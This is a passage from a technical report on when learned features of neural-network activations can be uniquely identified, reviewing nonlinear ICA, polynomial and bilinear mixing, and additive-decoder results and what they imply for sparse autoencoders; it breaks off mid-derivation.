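Auxiliary information can help even when it leaves some features unchanged. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) derives 30 existing identification results from the idea that some group of features keeps a property, such as its distribution, across several known data sets. The property must break if any feature from outside is mixed into the group. This separates the group from all other features but leaves the features within it mixed together.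 The differences between data sets don't have to come from causal interventions.

### Coordinates that depend on few features

The alternative is to leave the features' distribution alone and restrict which coordinates each feature affects. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* calls its condition structural sparsity. It requires that, for each feature, some set of activation coordinates has only that feature in common. For example, let x₁ depend on z₁ and z₂, x₂ on z₂ and z₃, and x₃ on z₁ and z₃. Then only z₁ affects both x₁ and x₃, only z₂ affects both x₁ and x₂, and only z₃ affects both x₂ and x₃. Each coordinate still depends on two features, and every pair of features can interact in the coordinate they share.

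The theorem assumes independent features, a smooth invertible g and exactly as many coordinates as features. The fitted map must also have no more dependencies than the true one. A penalty on dependencies encourages this. Under these conditions, each recovered feature is an invertible function of one true feature.

A further condition requires each coordinate's derivatives to vary enough as the features change. A coordinate that is linear in two features, such as z₁ + z₂, fails this condition because its derivatives are constant. Adding the interaction z₁z₂ can supply the variation, because the derivatives become 1 + z₂ and 1 + z₁.

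The two-coordinate example from earlier does not satisfy structural sparsity. Its second feature, z₂, affects only x₂, which z₁ also affects, so no set of coordinates singles out z₂. The true map and the map for the false pair v₁, v₂ each have three dependencies between features and coordinates, so preferring the sparser map does not favor the true features.

*Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (2021) uses a stronger condition, that every feature has some coordinates that depend on it alone. The literature calls these coordinates "anchor features", but this report calls them "anchor coordinates" because they are parts of the observed data. The paper proves that the covariance of the data determines which coordinates are anchors, and that knowing the anchors determines each feature up to a function of that feature.

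Moran and Krishnan (2026), in *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis*, generalised the result. They require each feature to have at least two anchor coordinates that follow the same strictly monotone function up to a constant factor. If one anchor is f(z₁) plus noise and the other is 2f(z₁) plus separate noise, the second has twice the first one's covariance with every other coordinate, so their rows of the covariance matrix are proportional outside the anchors' own entries. Further conditions ensure that only anchors of the same feature produce this pattern. The data then determine the number of features, which coordinates depend on each, and the distribution of the features, up to reordering the features and transforming each one separately.

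The features don't have to be independent, and they can interact in any coordinate that is not an anchor. For example, in the activation (z₁, 2z₁, z₂, 3z₂, z₁z₂) plus a little noise, the first two rows of the covariance matrix are proportional, and so are the next two, so the last coordinate can hold the product. But the proof also requires each anchor to covary with at least one coordinate besides its partner. It fails if z₁ and z₂ are independent with mean zero, because z₁ then has no covariance with z₂ or z₁z₂.

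Moran and Krishnan tested the method on 30 simulated data sets, each with 100 coordinates and 14 features. Eight features were shared by three studies, and each study had two of its own. The method recovered the pattern of dependence well and beat a linear method. The nonlinear coordinates in these simulations were sums of squared features, so the features never interacted, and the experiment did not test the products that the theorem covers.

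### Do activations meet these conditions?

Under all three results in the table, the features are determined only up to their order and an invertible function applied to each one.

| Result | Number of features | Independence | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khemakhem and colleagues, Gaussian features with changing mean and variance | Up to 4,096, which would need 8,193 contexts | Required within each context | Any |
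| *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* | Exactly 4,096 | Required | Any |
| Moran and Krishnan | Up to 2,048 | Not required | Any outside anchor coordinates |

Superposition violates the assumptions of every result in the table. If more than 4,096 features vary freely, any continuous map into 4,096 coordinates sends two different settings of the features to the same activation. Sparsity may prevent such collisions, because only k features vary at once. But then most features are exactly zero most of the time, and iVAE's theorem doesn't cover them because it assumes features with a density over an open region. It excludes on-off features for the same reason.

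Token position is the easiest auxiliary variable to obtain. A long text has thousands of positions, but only linearly independent changes in the features' distribution count toward the theorem's requirement. If position mainly affects a few features, such as ones that mark the start of a text, thousands of positions contribute only a few such changes. Document type probably affects more features, but it would be hard to find 8,193 types that affect them in different enough ways. The previous token has tens of thousands of possible values, so it is a better candidate by number of values alone.

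Conditioning on more context also has a limit. An ordinary language model computes an activation deterministically from the tokens up to that point, so if the auxiliary variable s is the whole context, the activation no longer varies and there is no distribution to compare. So s has to carry enough information to shift the distribution of the features, but not so much that it determines them.

Independence within each context is harder to defend. A feature for "dog" and a feature for "animal" occur together in news reports, in novels and in computer code, so using document type as the context would not make them independent. Using the previous token as the context wouldn't either. Moran and Krishnan's result avoids this problem because it allows dependent features.

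This route needs anchor coordinates instead, and those depend on the choice of axes. If a layer's features have no special relation to its neurons, every neuron may respond to many features, leaving no anchors. This is a concern for the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Neurons inside the MLP blocks are more promising because Arora and colleagues found that they form a sparse basis, in which a behaviour can involve few neurons. That finding doesn't show that any neuron depends on few features, however. Researchers can look for anchors by searching for neurons whose covariances with all other neurons are proportional. Finding none would rule out this route for that layer.

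### Guarantees for language-model representations

Some recent theory combines nonlinear ICA with sparsity. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) combines results on identifying features up to a linear map with results on when non-negative sparse codes are unique. Extra information about the distribution removes the nonlinear part of the mixing, so sparsity only has to remove the linear part that remains.

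*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas directly to language models. It defines a concept as a discrete hidden variable, such as tense or sentiment, and assumes that the concepts z generate both a text t and its next token y. Once we know the concepts, the text and the next token are independent. The concepts may depend on one another in any way.

The language model computes an activation x from the text and gives each possible next token a probability proportional to exp(x·w_y), where w_y is that token's output vector. For any two tokens,

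log p(y | t) − log p(y₀ | t) = x·(w_y − w_y₀).

If d + 1 tokens have linearly independent differences of this kind, their probabilities determine x completely. This condition closely resembles the one in iVAE, which requires enough contexts, except that next tokens replace auxiliary values. A vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens should easily satisfy the condition.

Liu and colleagues then show that, under two further conditions,

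x ≈ A ℓ(t) + b,

where ℓ(t) lists the log probabilities log p(zᵢ | t) of every value of every concept. What adds up is therefore how probable each concept is given the text, on a log scale, rather than the concept itself. The result concerns the activation that the model multiplies by its output vectors, so it covers the end of the network and not the middle layers where researchers often train SAEs.

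The first of these conditions is that the text leaves almost no uncertainty about the concepts. This is reasonable for the language of a long passage but less so for the sentiment of a short one. The second is that learning the next token changes the probabilities of the concepts very little. More exactly, the total variation distance between p(z | y) and p(z | y₀), which measures how far apart two distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1, must shrink to zero as the uncertainty does. Liu and colleagues defend this by arguing that a single token usually relates to few concepts, but a token that relates to only one concept can violate the condition. Seeing "le" makes French very likely and seeing "the" makes it very unlikely, so the distance between the two distributions is close to 1.

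The theorem also doesn't determine which concepts to use. Its conditions depend only on the concepts' joint values, so they still hold after any one-to-one relabelling of those values. If "negated" and "true" satisfy the conditions, so do "negated" and the XOR of the two. Adding the combination "star and coffee" as a third concept doesn't violate the conditions, because concepts may depend on one another. The log probabilities would then include a term for the combination, which plays the same role as a product atom in a dictionary.

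Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, even with a fixed list of concepts, many solutions give the same activations, especially when there are more concepts than dimensions. They use sparsity to choose among them. Their sparse ConCA (Concept Component Analysis) is an autoencoder like an SAE, but it uses normalisation or dropout in place of the usual nonlinear activation function and applies the sparsity penalty to an approximate exponential of the code. If the code holds log probabilities, an entry of zero means that a concept is certain, so penalising the raw values would wrongly push concepts towards certainty.

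ConCA was trained on representations from Pythia, Gemma and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each of 27 counterfactual pairs, which differed in a single concept, a supervised probe was trained to estimate that concept's log probability. ConCA's features had correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80 with the probes, against 0.60 to 0.70 for three kinds of SAE. One of the SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately than ConCA did. On 113 classification tasks with few training examples, ConCA often did better, but the differences were not statistically significant. Its advantage was more consistent on eight tasks in which the test data differed from the training data.

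The correlations are the most direct evidence that ConCA recovers what its theory describes, but they somewhat favour ConCA because the probes estimate the quantity it was designed to represent. A correlation of 0.75 also leaves 44% of the variance in a probe's output unexplained.

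## Polynomial mixing: when products make features unique

Nonlinear ICA puts almost no restrictions on the mixing map g and gets uniqueness from the features' distribution or from anchor coordinates. The alternative is to restrict g. If g is a polynomial, data without an auxiliary variable can rule out most false sets of features, even when the features depend on one another in almost any way. Products help because mixing two features usually turns an allowed product into terms that g doesn't contain. However, each product needs its own direction in activation space, and a language model's activations have far too few dimensions for that.

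### Polynomials leave only linear mixing

Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, study maps that are polynomials of degree p. For two features and p = 2, such a map is

x = g₀ + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₁² + g₄z₁z₂ + g₅z₂².

The vectors g₀ to g₅ are the columns of a coefficient matrix G. The paper's first theorem assumes that G has full column rank, so no column is a linear combination of the others. It also assumes that the features fill an open region, which means that every small change is possible around at least one setting of the features. Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs every activation exactly, its decoder is a polynomial of the same degree p, and its features z′ also fill an open region. Then z′ = Mz + m for some invertible matrix M and vector m. This is an affine map, which combines linear mixing with shifts.

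The proof counts degrees, and one feature is enough to see how. Let x have three coordinates and let p = 2. The true map and the learned decoder give the same activations, so

H (1, z′, z′²)ᵀ = G (1, z, z²)ᵀ,

where H is the decoder's coefficient matrix. As z varies, the right-hand side spans all three dimensions, so H must be invertible. Multiplying by its inverse shows that z′ and z′² are both polynomials in z of degree at most two. If z′ had degree two, z′² would have degree four, which is too high. So z′ has degree one, and z′ = αz + β.

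The open region matters because two polynomials that agree on an open region have the same coefficients, and therefore the same degree. The argument fails for an on-off feature, which takes only the values 0 and 1, because z⁴ = z at both values even though the two polynomials have different degrees. In the full proof for several features, each true feature is written as a polynomial in the new ones, and the same degree comparison applies to its pth power.

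The decoder's degree has to match the map's. If z₁ = z₁′ + z₂′² and z₂ = z₂′, a map of degree two in z becomes one of degree four in z′, so a decoder of degree four could fit the data exactly with features that are not a linear mixture of the true ones. Ahuja and colleagues show that a learner can find an unknown degree by starting with a high one, requiring H to have full column rank, and lowering the degree until exact reconstruction becomes possible.

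Real networks are not exact polynomials, but an extension covers maps that a polynomial approximates closely. Under this extension, the recovered features are approximately affine in the true ones, and the approximation improves as the features' range grows. The extension also assumes that the recovered features stay away from zero, whereas the features in a sparse code are zero most of the time.

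### From linear mixing to single features

If the learned features are linear mixtures of the true ones, none of their labels is reliable. Ahuja and colleagues also prove that the mixing can be removed if the true features have independent support, meaning that every value of one feature can occur with every value of another. The features may still be strongly correlated, because the condition concerns which combinations are possible, not how common they are. Each feature must also be bounded and take values all the way up to both ends of its range. An autoencoder whose learned features also have independent support then recovers the true features up to order, scale and shift.

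To see why, take two features that range over the square from 0 to 1, and suppose that a recovered feature z₁′ = αz₁ + βz₂ depends on both. It reaches its maximum at only one corner of the square. That corner fixes both z₁ and z₂, so the other recovered feature can take only one value there. Since it can take other values elsewhere, the two recovered features don't have independent support. Linear ICA detects a rotated square in much the same way, but it requires the features to be statistically independent, while this argument uses only the outline of the data.

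Language features often violate even this weaker condition. If "dog" always implies "animal", the "dog" feature is never high when the "animal" feature is low. If a text is either French or German, the features for the two languages are never both high.

Ahuja and colleagues tested both theorems on simulated activations with 200 coordinates, six or ten features, and polynomials of degree two or three. With independent uniform features, a linear regression from the learned features to the true ones had an R² of 0.99 or 1.00. When the features causally influenced one another, the R² ranged from 0.72 to 0.99, although the first theorem does not depend on how the features are related. Imperfect training probably explains most of that gap. With ten features and degree three, the polynomial has 286 terms, so 200 coordinates can't satisfy the rank condition. The R² for uniform features was still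 0.99 in that case, which suggests that the condition is sufficient but not always necessary.

The team then searched for the linear map that made the supports as independent as possible. The mean correlation with the true features was 91% to 99% for uniform features and 59% to 73% for causally related ones, whose supports were not independent.

Interventions that hold a feature at a fixed value can also remove the linear mixing. In *Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning via Weak Distributional Invariances*, Ahuja, Mansouri and Wang (2023) use milder differences between data sets. They pool the data to recover the features up to an affine map, then use the invariance idea that Yao and colleagues describe to separate the stable features from the rest.

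### The running example with continuous features

The running example x = a z₁ + b z₂ + c z₁z₂ contains a product but no squares, which allows a stronger result. Suppose z₁ and z₂ fill an open region and a, b and c are linearly independent. Suppose another pair, u₁ and u₂, gives the same activations through a map of the same form, possibly with an offset.

Since a, b and c are independent, linear readouts of x can recover z₁, z₂ and z₁z₂ separately. The functions 1, u₁, u₂ and u₁u₂ must therefore be able to reproduce 1, z₁, z₂ and z₁z₂ by linear combination. Four functions span at most four dimensions, so the two sets span the same space, and we can write

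u₁ = α₀ + α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + α₃z₁z₂,
u₂ = β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₁z₂.

The product u₁u₂ must lie in this space too. Multiplying it out gives five kinds of term that do not belong there, and each must have a coefficient of zero:

| Term in u₁u₂ | Condition |
|---|---|
| z₁² | α₁β₁ = 0 |
| z₂² | α₂β₂ = 0 |
| z₁²z₂ | α₁β₃ + α₃β₁ = 0 |
| z₁z₂² | α₂β₃ + α₃β₂ = 0 |
| z₁²z₂² | α₃β₃ = 0 |

If α₃ were not zero, the last condition would make β₃ zero, and the two before it would then make β₁ and β₂ zero. That would leave u₂ constant, which is impossible. So α₃ = 0, and β₃ = 0 by the same argument. The first two conditions then imply that no true feature appears in both u₁ and u₂. Each new feature is therefore one of the true features, rescaled and shifted.

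With c = 0, by contrast, u₁ = z₁ + z₂ and u₂ = z₁ − z₂, or any other invertible mixture, would be as good as the original pair. The interaction rules these out, which makes the true features easier to identify, provided the decoder can represent the interaction.

The result extends to any number of features if every pair has a product atom and all the atoms are linearly independent. Each product uᵢuⱼ has degree at most two, so every uᵢ has degree one. No uᵢuⱼ can contain a square, so no true feature can appear in two different uᵢ.

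Allowing squares in the decoder brings the linear mixing back. The substitution that hid the interaction between Gaussian features, u₁ = z₁ + z₂ and u₂ = z₁ − z₂, now does so for features with any distribution:

x = ½(a + b) u₁ + ½(a − b) u₂ + ¼c u₁² − ¼c u₂².

The two new features each have a curved effect and don't interact. The first theorem of Ahuja and colleagues allows the square of every feature, so it guarantees recovery only up to an affine map.

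With three features, if all three pairs interact and the product atoms are independent, no linear mixing makes the map additive. If one did, the three products would be combinations of three squares u₁², u₂² and u₃². Both sets span three dimensions, so each square would also be a combination of z₁z₂, z₁z₃ and z₂z₃. This is impossible, because the square of a mixture of features always contains the square of at least one of them, and the three products contain no squared feature.

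### A direction that depends on the zero point

The remaining shifts also change the atoms' directions. As before, shifting z₁ by s turns the atom of z₂ from b into b − sc, and shifting z₂ by t turns the atom of z₁ from a into a − tc. As s varies, b − sc takes every direction in the plane of b and c, up to sign, except that of c. The data determine the direction of c, the plane containing a and c, and the plane containing b and c, but neither a nor b on its own. Two training runs could find the same feature with different zero points and produce atoms pointing in quite different directions.

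Fixing the offset removes this ambiguity. The two shifts add −sa − tb + stc to the offset, and since a, b and c are independent, this is zero only if s and t are both zero. Knowing the activation that corresponds to "all features off" is therefore enough. SAEs learn their offset from the data, so they have to rely on sparsity to determine the zero points.

### The same problem in signal processing

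Signal-processing researchers study the same map under the name bilinear source separation. Much of their work concerns satellite images, in which each pixel records light at many wavelengths. When light bounces off two materials before reaching the camera, it adds the product of their spectra to the pixel. *Hyperspectral Unmixing Based on Constrained Bilinear or Linear-Quadratic Matrix Factorization* (Benhalouche, Deville and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes bilinear models, in which the only products are of different spectra, from linear-quadratic models, which also include squares.

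The multiplication happens separately at each wavelength, so wavelengths correspond to tokens and pixels correspond to activation coordinates.

| Source separation | Language model | Satellite image |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Feature | Spectrum of one material |
| Sample | Token | Wavelength |
| Sensor, or observed mixture | Activation coordinate | Pixel |

Deville, in *Matrix Factorization for Bilinear Blind Source Separation*, proved the two-source case in 2015. The proof solves the same five equations as above, but its model has no offset, so it leaves only order and scale undetermined. Instead of an open region, it assumes that eight products are linearly independent across the samples:

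z₁, z₂, z₁², z₁z₂, z₂², z₁²z₂, z₁z₂², z₁²z₂².

On-off features fail this condition. Since z² = z, the eight products reduce to three: z₁, z₂ and z₁z₂. The terms that should expose a false pair then turn into allowed ones. For u₁ = z₁ and u₂ = z₁ XOR z₂ = z₁ + z₂ − 2z₁z₂, the product is

u₁u₂ = z₁² + z₁z₂ − 2z₁²z₂ = z₁ − z₁z₂,

which lies in the allowed space. Products therefore don't help to choose between the relabellings of on-off features.

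Two features that cannot be uniquely recovered when each is only on or off can be recovered if each takes a third value. If each can be off, weak or strong and all nine combinations occur, the eight products are linearly independent.

*From separability/identifiability properties of bilinear and linear-quadratic mixture matrix factorization* (Deville, 2019) treats the general case. *Provably robust blind source separation of linear-quadratic near-separable mixtures* (Kervazo, Gillis and Dobigeon, 2020) summarises the result and its limits. If r sources follow a bilinear model without noise, any exact factorisation recovers them up to order and scale, provided that the data matrix has rank r(r + 1)/2 and products of up to four sources are linearly independent. The rank condition requires every pair of sources to interact somewhere in the data. The result doesn't cover squares, as expected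 from the mixture of z₁ and z₂ above.

### Exact fits and close fits

These theorems concern exact reconstruction, and a close fit is much weaker evidence that the recovered features are correct. Deville ran 100 simulations with two material spectra, ten wavelengths and ten pixels. Each run started with estimated spectra that had errors of roughly 8% to 16%, and the algorithm then minimised the reconstruction error. That error ended below 1% in every run, but some of the estimated spectra ended further from the true ones than they had started. Choosing the runs with the lowest reconstruction error did not solve the problem.

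The running example suggests why. Without the product term, the map is linear, and any invertible mixture of z₁ and z₂ fits it exactly. The error from a false mixture therefore never has to exceed the product term itself. As in the on-off example, that error is small if c is small or the two features are rarely active together. An SAE's reconstruction error is typically larger than the error that many interactions would each cause, so it is a poor guide to whether the SAE has separated the features.

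The encoder is less of an obstacle, because linearly independent atoms have exact linear readouts. *Blind Source Separation of Overdetermined Linear-Quadratic Mixtures* reports that linear structures can also invert linear-quadratic mixtures with more sensors than sources, but that some simple ICA strategies fail to find the right structure.

Extra constraints can make separation more reliable. Benhalouche and colleagues require all spectra to be non-negative, which is physically correct for reflected light, and report much better results than earlier methods gave. Kervazo and colleagues make the stronger assumption of near-separability, which means that each material in an image fills at least one pixel by itself, apart from noise. Their algorithm picks out these pixels one at a time, and after each choice it removes everything that the chosen spectra and their products can explain. It doesn't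 require any pixel to contain only a product.

With non-negative mixing coefficients that sum to at most one, and further conditions on the spectra, this approach approximately recovers the sources even with noise and squared terms. Applied to activations, near-separability means that each feature has a coordinate that depends on it alone, which is the anchor condition again. It does not mean that each feature is active alone on some token, because the pixels that Kervazo and colleagues call "samples" correspond to activation coordinates. The non-negative coefficients are a poor match for the residual stream, where a feature can increase or decrease a coordinate.

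### What the rank condition demands

The rank condition fails in the running example when c lies in the plane of a and b. If c = λa + μb, then

x = a (z₁ + λz₁z₂) + b (z₂ + μz₁z₂).

The two expressions in brackets are themselves features, and they add. No linear readout can separate the product from z₁ and z₂, so the five equations no longer apply. The on-off example with c = −2b, where the XOR description was additive, is one such case. The two-coordinate example whose percentiles gave a false independent pair is another, because two coordinates can't hold three linearly independent vectors.

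Three vectors in 768 dimensions, the width of the language model GPT-2 small, are rarely linearly dependent by accident. The difficulty is the number of pairs. If all pairs of r features interact, the features and their products need r(r + 1)/2 independent atoms. That is 741 atoms for 38 features and 780 for 39, so 768 dimensions allow at most 38 features. A typical small SAE has 4,096 atoms. If each stood for a feature and all pairs interacted, the activations would need about 8.4 million dimensions. Ahuja and colleagues' first theorem also includes squares and a constant, which lowers the limit to 37 features for degree two and 14 for degree three.

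Language models can supply enough tokens. Extending Deville's list of eight products to 38 features gives about 110,000 products, and running a model on a few books yields that many tokens. The requirement is harder to meet in remote sensing. Kervazo and colleagues calculate that ten materials need 385 wavelengths, but a well-known airborne sensor records only 224.

Most pairs of features in a language model probably don't interact, so counting only the terms present would be fairer. Ahuja and colleagues prove a version of their first theorem for such sparse polynomials, in which the dimension d only has to be at least the number of those terms. Each feature must appear as a term by itself, and the map must also contain a high power, zᵢᵒ with o ≥ (p + 1)/2. For degree two, this means a square.

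The theorem asks for such a power of at least one feature, but its proof uses one for every feature, and a small example shows that this is necessary. Let x = (z₁, z₂, z₁²) and define z₂′ = z₂ − z₁². Then

x = (z₁, z₂′ + z₁², z₁²),

which is still a polynomial of degree two, although z₂′ is not an affine function of the true features.

The running example has no squares, so this theorem doesn't cover it. In maps of degree two, however, a feature's product with another feature constrains it just as its square would. If z₁z₂ has its own atom and we write the true features as polynomials in the new ones, the degrees of z₁ and z₂ must add up to at most two. Since neither is constant, both have degree one.

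A feature that takes part in no product lacks this protection. Add a third feature to the example, with atom e and no interactions, and put z₃ = z₃′ − λz₁z₂. Then

x = a z₁ + b z₂ + (c − λe) z₁z₂ + e z₃′.

The map keeps the same form and the same atoms a, b and e, but z₃′ = z₃ + λz₁z₂ also responds when the first two features are active together. For example, a feature for city names might also respond to "star" and "coffee" together, and the error would not show in the reconstruction. Sparsity would usually favour the original z₃, because z₃′ is active more often.

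Features that don't interact with each other can also mix linearly. Suppose that only z₁z₂ and z₃z₄ occur, and replace z₁ with u₁ = z₁ − z₃. The product z₁z₂ becomes u₁z₂ + z₃z₂, which contains no squares, so a bilinear decoder can represent it. The new description has three products instead of two, so preferring fewer interactions would rule it out, but requiring exact reconstruction alone does not. These two examples explain why Deville's theorem requires every pair to interact. Having fewer interactions makes the dimension count easier to satisfy, but it also rules out fewer alternative descriptions.

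None of these versions covers superposition. Even without products, full column rank requires the features' atoms to be linearly independent, so r can't exceed d.

### Sparse features do not fill an open region

Exact sparsity also violates the assumption of an open region. Take three features, at most two of which are active at once. Their possible values lie on the three coordinate planes of a three-dimensional space, which contain no ball, however small. The same holds whenever k is smaller than r. As stated, the theorems of Ahuja and colleagues therefore don't apply to exactly sparse features. Treating inactive features as very small instead of zero would formally satisfy the assumption, but uniqueness would then depend on tiny variations that noise could hide.

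For bilinear maps, the argument works without an open region as long as products of up to four features are linearly independent. Sparse features can meet this condition if k is at least four. For example, they meet it if every group of one to four features is sometimes active without any others, and each feature in the group takes at least two non-zero strengths in all combinations with the rest. But the limit of 38 features in 768 dimensions still applies, because all the product atoms have to be independent.

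An argument that works patch by patch could avoid that limit. A patch is the set of tokens on which the same k features are active. Within a patch, all other features are zero, and the active ones can fill a k-dimensional region. The derivation for bilinear maps then applies if the patch's atoms and product atoms are independent. This requires k(k + 1)/2 ≤ d, so with d = 768, up to 38 features could be active at once, and the total number of features could be much larger.

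Such an argument would first have to show that a rival dictionary can't divide the tokens differently. A rival might cover one true patch with several patches of its own. If it uses finitely many, at least one covers an open piece of the true patch, and the features match there. Extending the match to the whole patch would require that no other group of rival atoms, with its products, spans the same subspace. Independence within each patch does not guarantee this, because the condition applies to the whole dictionary, including every product atom.

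The argument would then have to join the patches. Suppose z₁ is active with z₂ on some tokens and with z₃ on others. If the zero points are unknown, the first patch determines only the plane spanned by a and the product atom c₁₂, and the second determines only the plane spanned by a and c₁₃. If a, c₁₂ and c₁₃ are linearly independent, the two planes meet only along a. A dictionary that uses the same atom for z₁ in both patches must therefore use the direction of a, which also fixes the zero points of z₂ and z₃. This method doesn't work for a feature that always appears with the same partner.

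The data would also have to contain enough patches to connect the features. 4,096 features form about 8.4 million pairs, and a large text collection could contain many of them. If 32 features are active at once, there are about 10⁸⁰ possible groups, and most groups that occur will occur only once. One token isn't enough to determine how activations vary within its patch, so a usable theorem would have to combine information from patches that share only some of their features.

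## Limits on how groups of features may interact

The polynomial theorems allow any two features to multiply, but most of them need a separate direction for every product. Other theorems sort the features into groups and limit only the interactions between groups, so g can take almost any form within a group. The data then identify each group as a whole, but not the individual features in it. These theorems need features with curved effects on the activation, whereas a linear dictionary assumes linear effects.

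### Sums of group functions

*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* studies maps of the form

x = g₁(Z₁) + g₂(Z₂) + … + g_K(Z_K),

where Z₁ to Z_K are separate groups of features and each function can be nonlinear. An image of two balls on a plain background is a typical case. Each group holds one ball's coordinates, and each function draws one ball.

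The theorem applies to an autoencoder that reconstructs every activation exactly and whose decoder has the same form and group sizes as the true map. It assumes that the maps are smooth and invertible, that each group function is one-to-one, that the features fill a connected region and that the true map is "sufficiently nonlinear". Each learned group is then an invertible function of exactly one true group. The features can depend on one another in almost any way, and no auxiliary variable is needed.

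If every group has one feature, each feature can be recovered up to order and an invertible function. Features in a larger group stay mixed with each other. For example, the learned features might describe a ball's position by its height and horizontal distance, or by its distances along two diagonals. Researchers also have to choose the groups before training, because the paper leaves learning them from data to future work.

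The proof is short for two single features. Let u₁ and u₂ be the learned features, and treat z₁ and z₂ as functions of them. The learned decoder is a function of u₁ plus a function of u₂, so differentiating it by u₁ and then by u₂ gives zero. The true map produces the same activations, so it must give zero too:

Σᵢ [gᵢ′(zᵢ) ∂²zᵢ/∂u₁∂u₂ + gᵢ″(zᵢ) (∂zᵢ/∂u₁)(∂zᵢ/∂u₂)] = 0.

This sum combines the four vectors g₁′, g₁″, g₂′ and g₂″. If they are linearly independent, all their coefficients must be zero. In particular, (∂zᵢ/∂u₁)(∂zᵢ/∂u₂) = 0, so each true feature changes with only one learned feature.

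The argument applies to each point separately, so the region must be connected. Suppose the two features are always either both below 0 or both above 1. Then u₁ could equal z₁ where both are below 0 and z₂ where both are above 1, without violating the equation anywhere.

### Why a linear decoder gains nothing

Sufficient nonlinearity requires the vectors of first and second derivatives to be linearly independent at every point. A single feature contributes one of each, so r single features give 2r vectors, and 768 dimensions allow at most 384 such features. A group of m features contributes m first derivatives and m(m + 1)/2 second derivatives. The proof adapts one from nonlinear ICA, replacing the 2r + 1 contexts used there with 2r coordinates that respond to the features in different ways.

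The paper gives an example with four coordinates:

x = (z₁, z₁², z₁³, z₁⁴) + (t, t², t³, t⁴), with t = z₂ + 1.

The determinant of the four derivative vectors is 24(t − z₁)⁴. It is never zero when z₁ lies between −1 and 0 and z₂ between 0 and 1, so the condition holds there. Each feature moves the activation along a curve that keeps changing direction.

An SAE's decoder is additive, with one feature per group, but each feature moves the activation along a straight line. If the true map has the same form, every gᵢ″ is zero and the equation above reduces to ∂²zᵢ/∂u₁∂u₂ = 0, which any invertible linear mixture satisfies. The theorem therefore doesn't reduce the ambiguity of a linear dictionary, and uniqueness has to come from sparsity or independence.

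If r atoms of an SAE's linear decoder reconstruct every activation exactly, the activations lie in a flat space of r dimensions, even if the true map g is curved. All derivatives of g lie in that space too, so 2r of them can't be linearly independent. An SAE with more atoms than features could approximate a curve by using different atoms for different stretches of it. Its atoms would then stand for ranges of a feature's strength, and the theorem wouldn't apply because the numbers of learned and true features would differ.

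### Turning products into sums

If every coordinate of x is a product of positive functions, one per group, then log x is a sum of functions, one per group, and the theorem applies to log x. More generally, if x is a known invertible function of an additive map, the theorem applies after inverting that function.

The running example contains sums as well as a product, but it is closer to this case than it looks. In any coordinate i where cᵢ is not zero,

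xᵢ + aᵢbᵢ/cᵢ = cᵢ (z₁ + bᵢ/cᵢ)(z₂ + aᵢ/cᵢ).

Adding the constant aᵢbᵢ/cᵢ to coordinate i makes it a function of z₁ times a function of z₂. A logarithm would then separate the two factors wherever they are positive. But these constants depend on the dictionary atoms, which have yet to be found.

### Two balls in an image

The same paper tested additive decoders on simulated images of two balls. In one data set, only the heights varied, and the training images never showed both balls in the upper half. In two others, the balls moved both horizontally and vertically, and their positions were independent in one and dependent in the other. The scores, averaged over ten training runs, measure how well the learned groups predict the true ones, with 100 being perfect.

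| Images | Non-additive decoder | Additive decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Heights only | 70.6 | 91.5 |
| Heights only, both balls in the unseen upper half | 73.7 | 89.5 |
| Both coordinates, sampled independently | 53.9 | 92.2 |
| Both coordinates, dependent | 78.1 | 99.9 |

Both kinds of decoder had small reconstruction errors, so a small error did not indicate that a model had separated the balls. A few bad runs account for most of the additive decoder's shortfall in separating them. When the positions were sampled independently, all but a couple of its runs separated the balls perfectly.

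The second row tests a further theorem, that the learned group functions equal the true ones up to constants that cancel in the sum. The functions therefore remain correct in combinations that never occurred in training. Only the additive decoder could draw both balls in the upper half. For a language model, an additive map would similarly let researchers predict the activation for a new combination of features.

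The researchers removed images in which one ball hid part of the other. Occlusion is an interaction because the front ball's position determines which pixels of the back ball are visible. An additive decoder cannot represent this interaction.

### Interaction asymmetry

Brady and colleagues relax additivity by letting different concepts interact, but only in simpler ways than the parts of one concept do. For example, a car can move along a street without changing the buildings, but moving its front half without its back half destroys the car. Two objects can also interact while both keep their structure, as when a shiny cylinder reflects on a cube.

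They measure complexity by derivatives. For n ≥ 1, two groups have interaction of at most order n if every derivative of g of order n + 1 that involves at least one feature from each group is zero. For n = 0, the groups must affect different coordinates of x. Order 1 is additivity. At order 2, cross derivatives between groups can be non-zero but must be constant. The general form for n ≥ 1 is

g(z) = Σₖ gₖ(Zₖ) + P(z),

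where P is a polynomial of degree at most n whose terms each contain features from at least two groups. For n = 2, P is a sum of pairwise products, as in the running example.

The asymmetry assumption then has two halves. Different groups have interaction of at most order n, and however we split a group into two parts, those parts have interaction of order n + 1 at every point. The second half must survive any linear change of the features within a group. A single feature can't be split, so the condition falls on its own derivatives:

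| n | Allowed between single features | Required of each single feature everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Effects on different coordinates only | Non-zero first derivative |
| 1 | Effects that add | Non-zero second derivative |
| 2 | Effects that add, plus pairwise products | Non-zero third derivative |

If the learned decoder also has interaction of at most order n between groups and reconstructs the activations exactly, each learned group is an invertible function of one true group. The theorem covers n = 0, 1 and 2, and places further conditions on the features' range and on the independence of the derivatives.

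All three proofs look for a term that the learned decoder cannot contain. For single features and n = 0, the derivatives of the learned decoder by u₁ and u₂ must have a product of zero in every coordinate. Written in terms of the true map, this product is a sum of terms

(∂g/∂zᵢ)² (∂zᵢ/∂u₁)(∂zᵢ/∂u₂).

Only one true feature affects each coordinate, so every term must be zero by itself. Since ∂g/∂zᵢ is not zero, zᵢ depends on only one of u₁ and u₂.

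For n = 1, the proof differentiates by u₁ and u₂, as above, and the second derivative of each feature's effect does the work. For n = 2, it differentiates once by u₁ and twice by u₂. The highest-order terms are then

(∂³g/∂zᵢ³) (∂zᵢ/∂u₁)(∂zᵢ/∂u₂)²,

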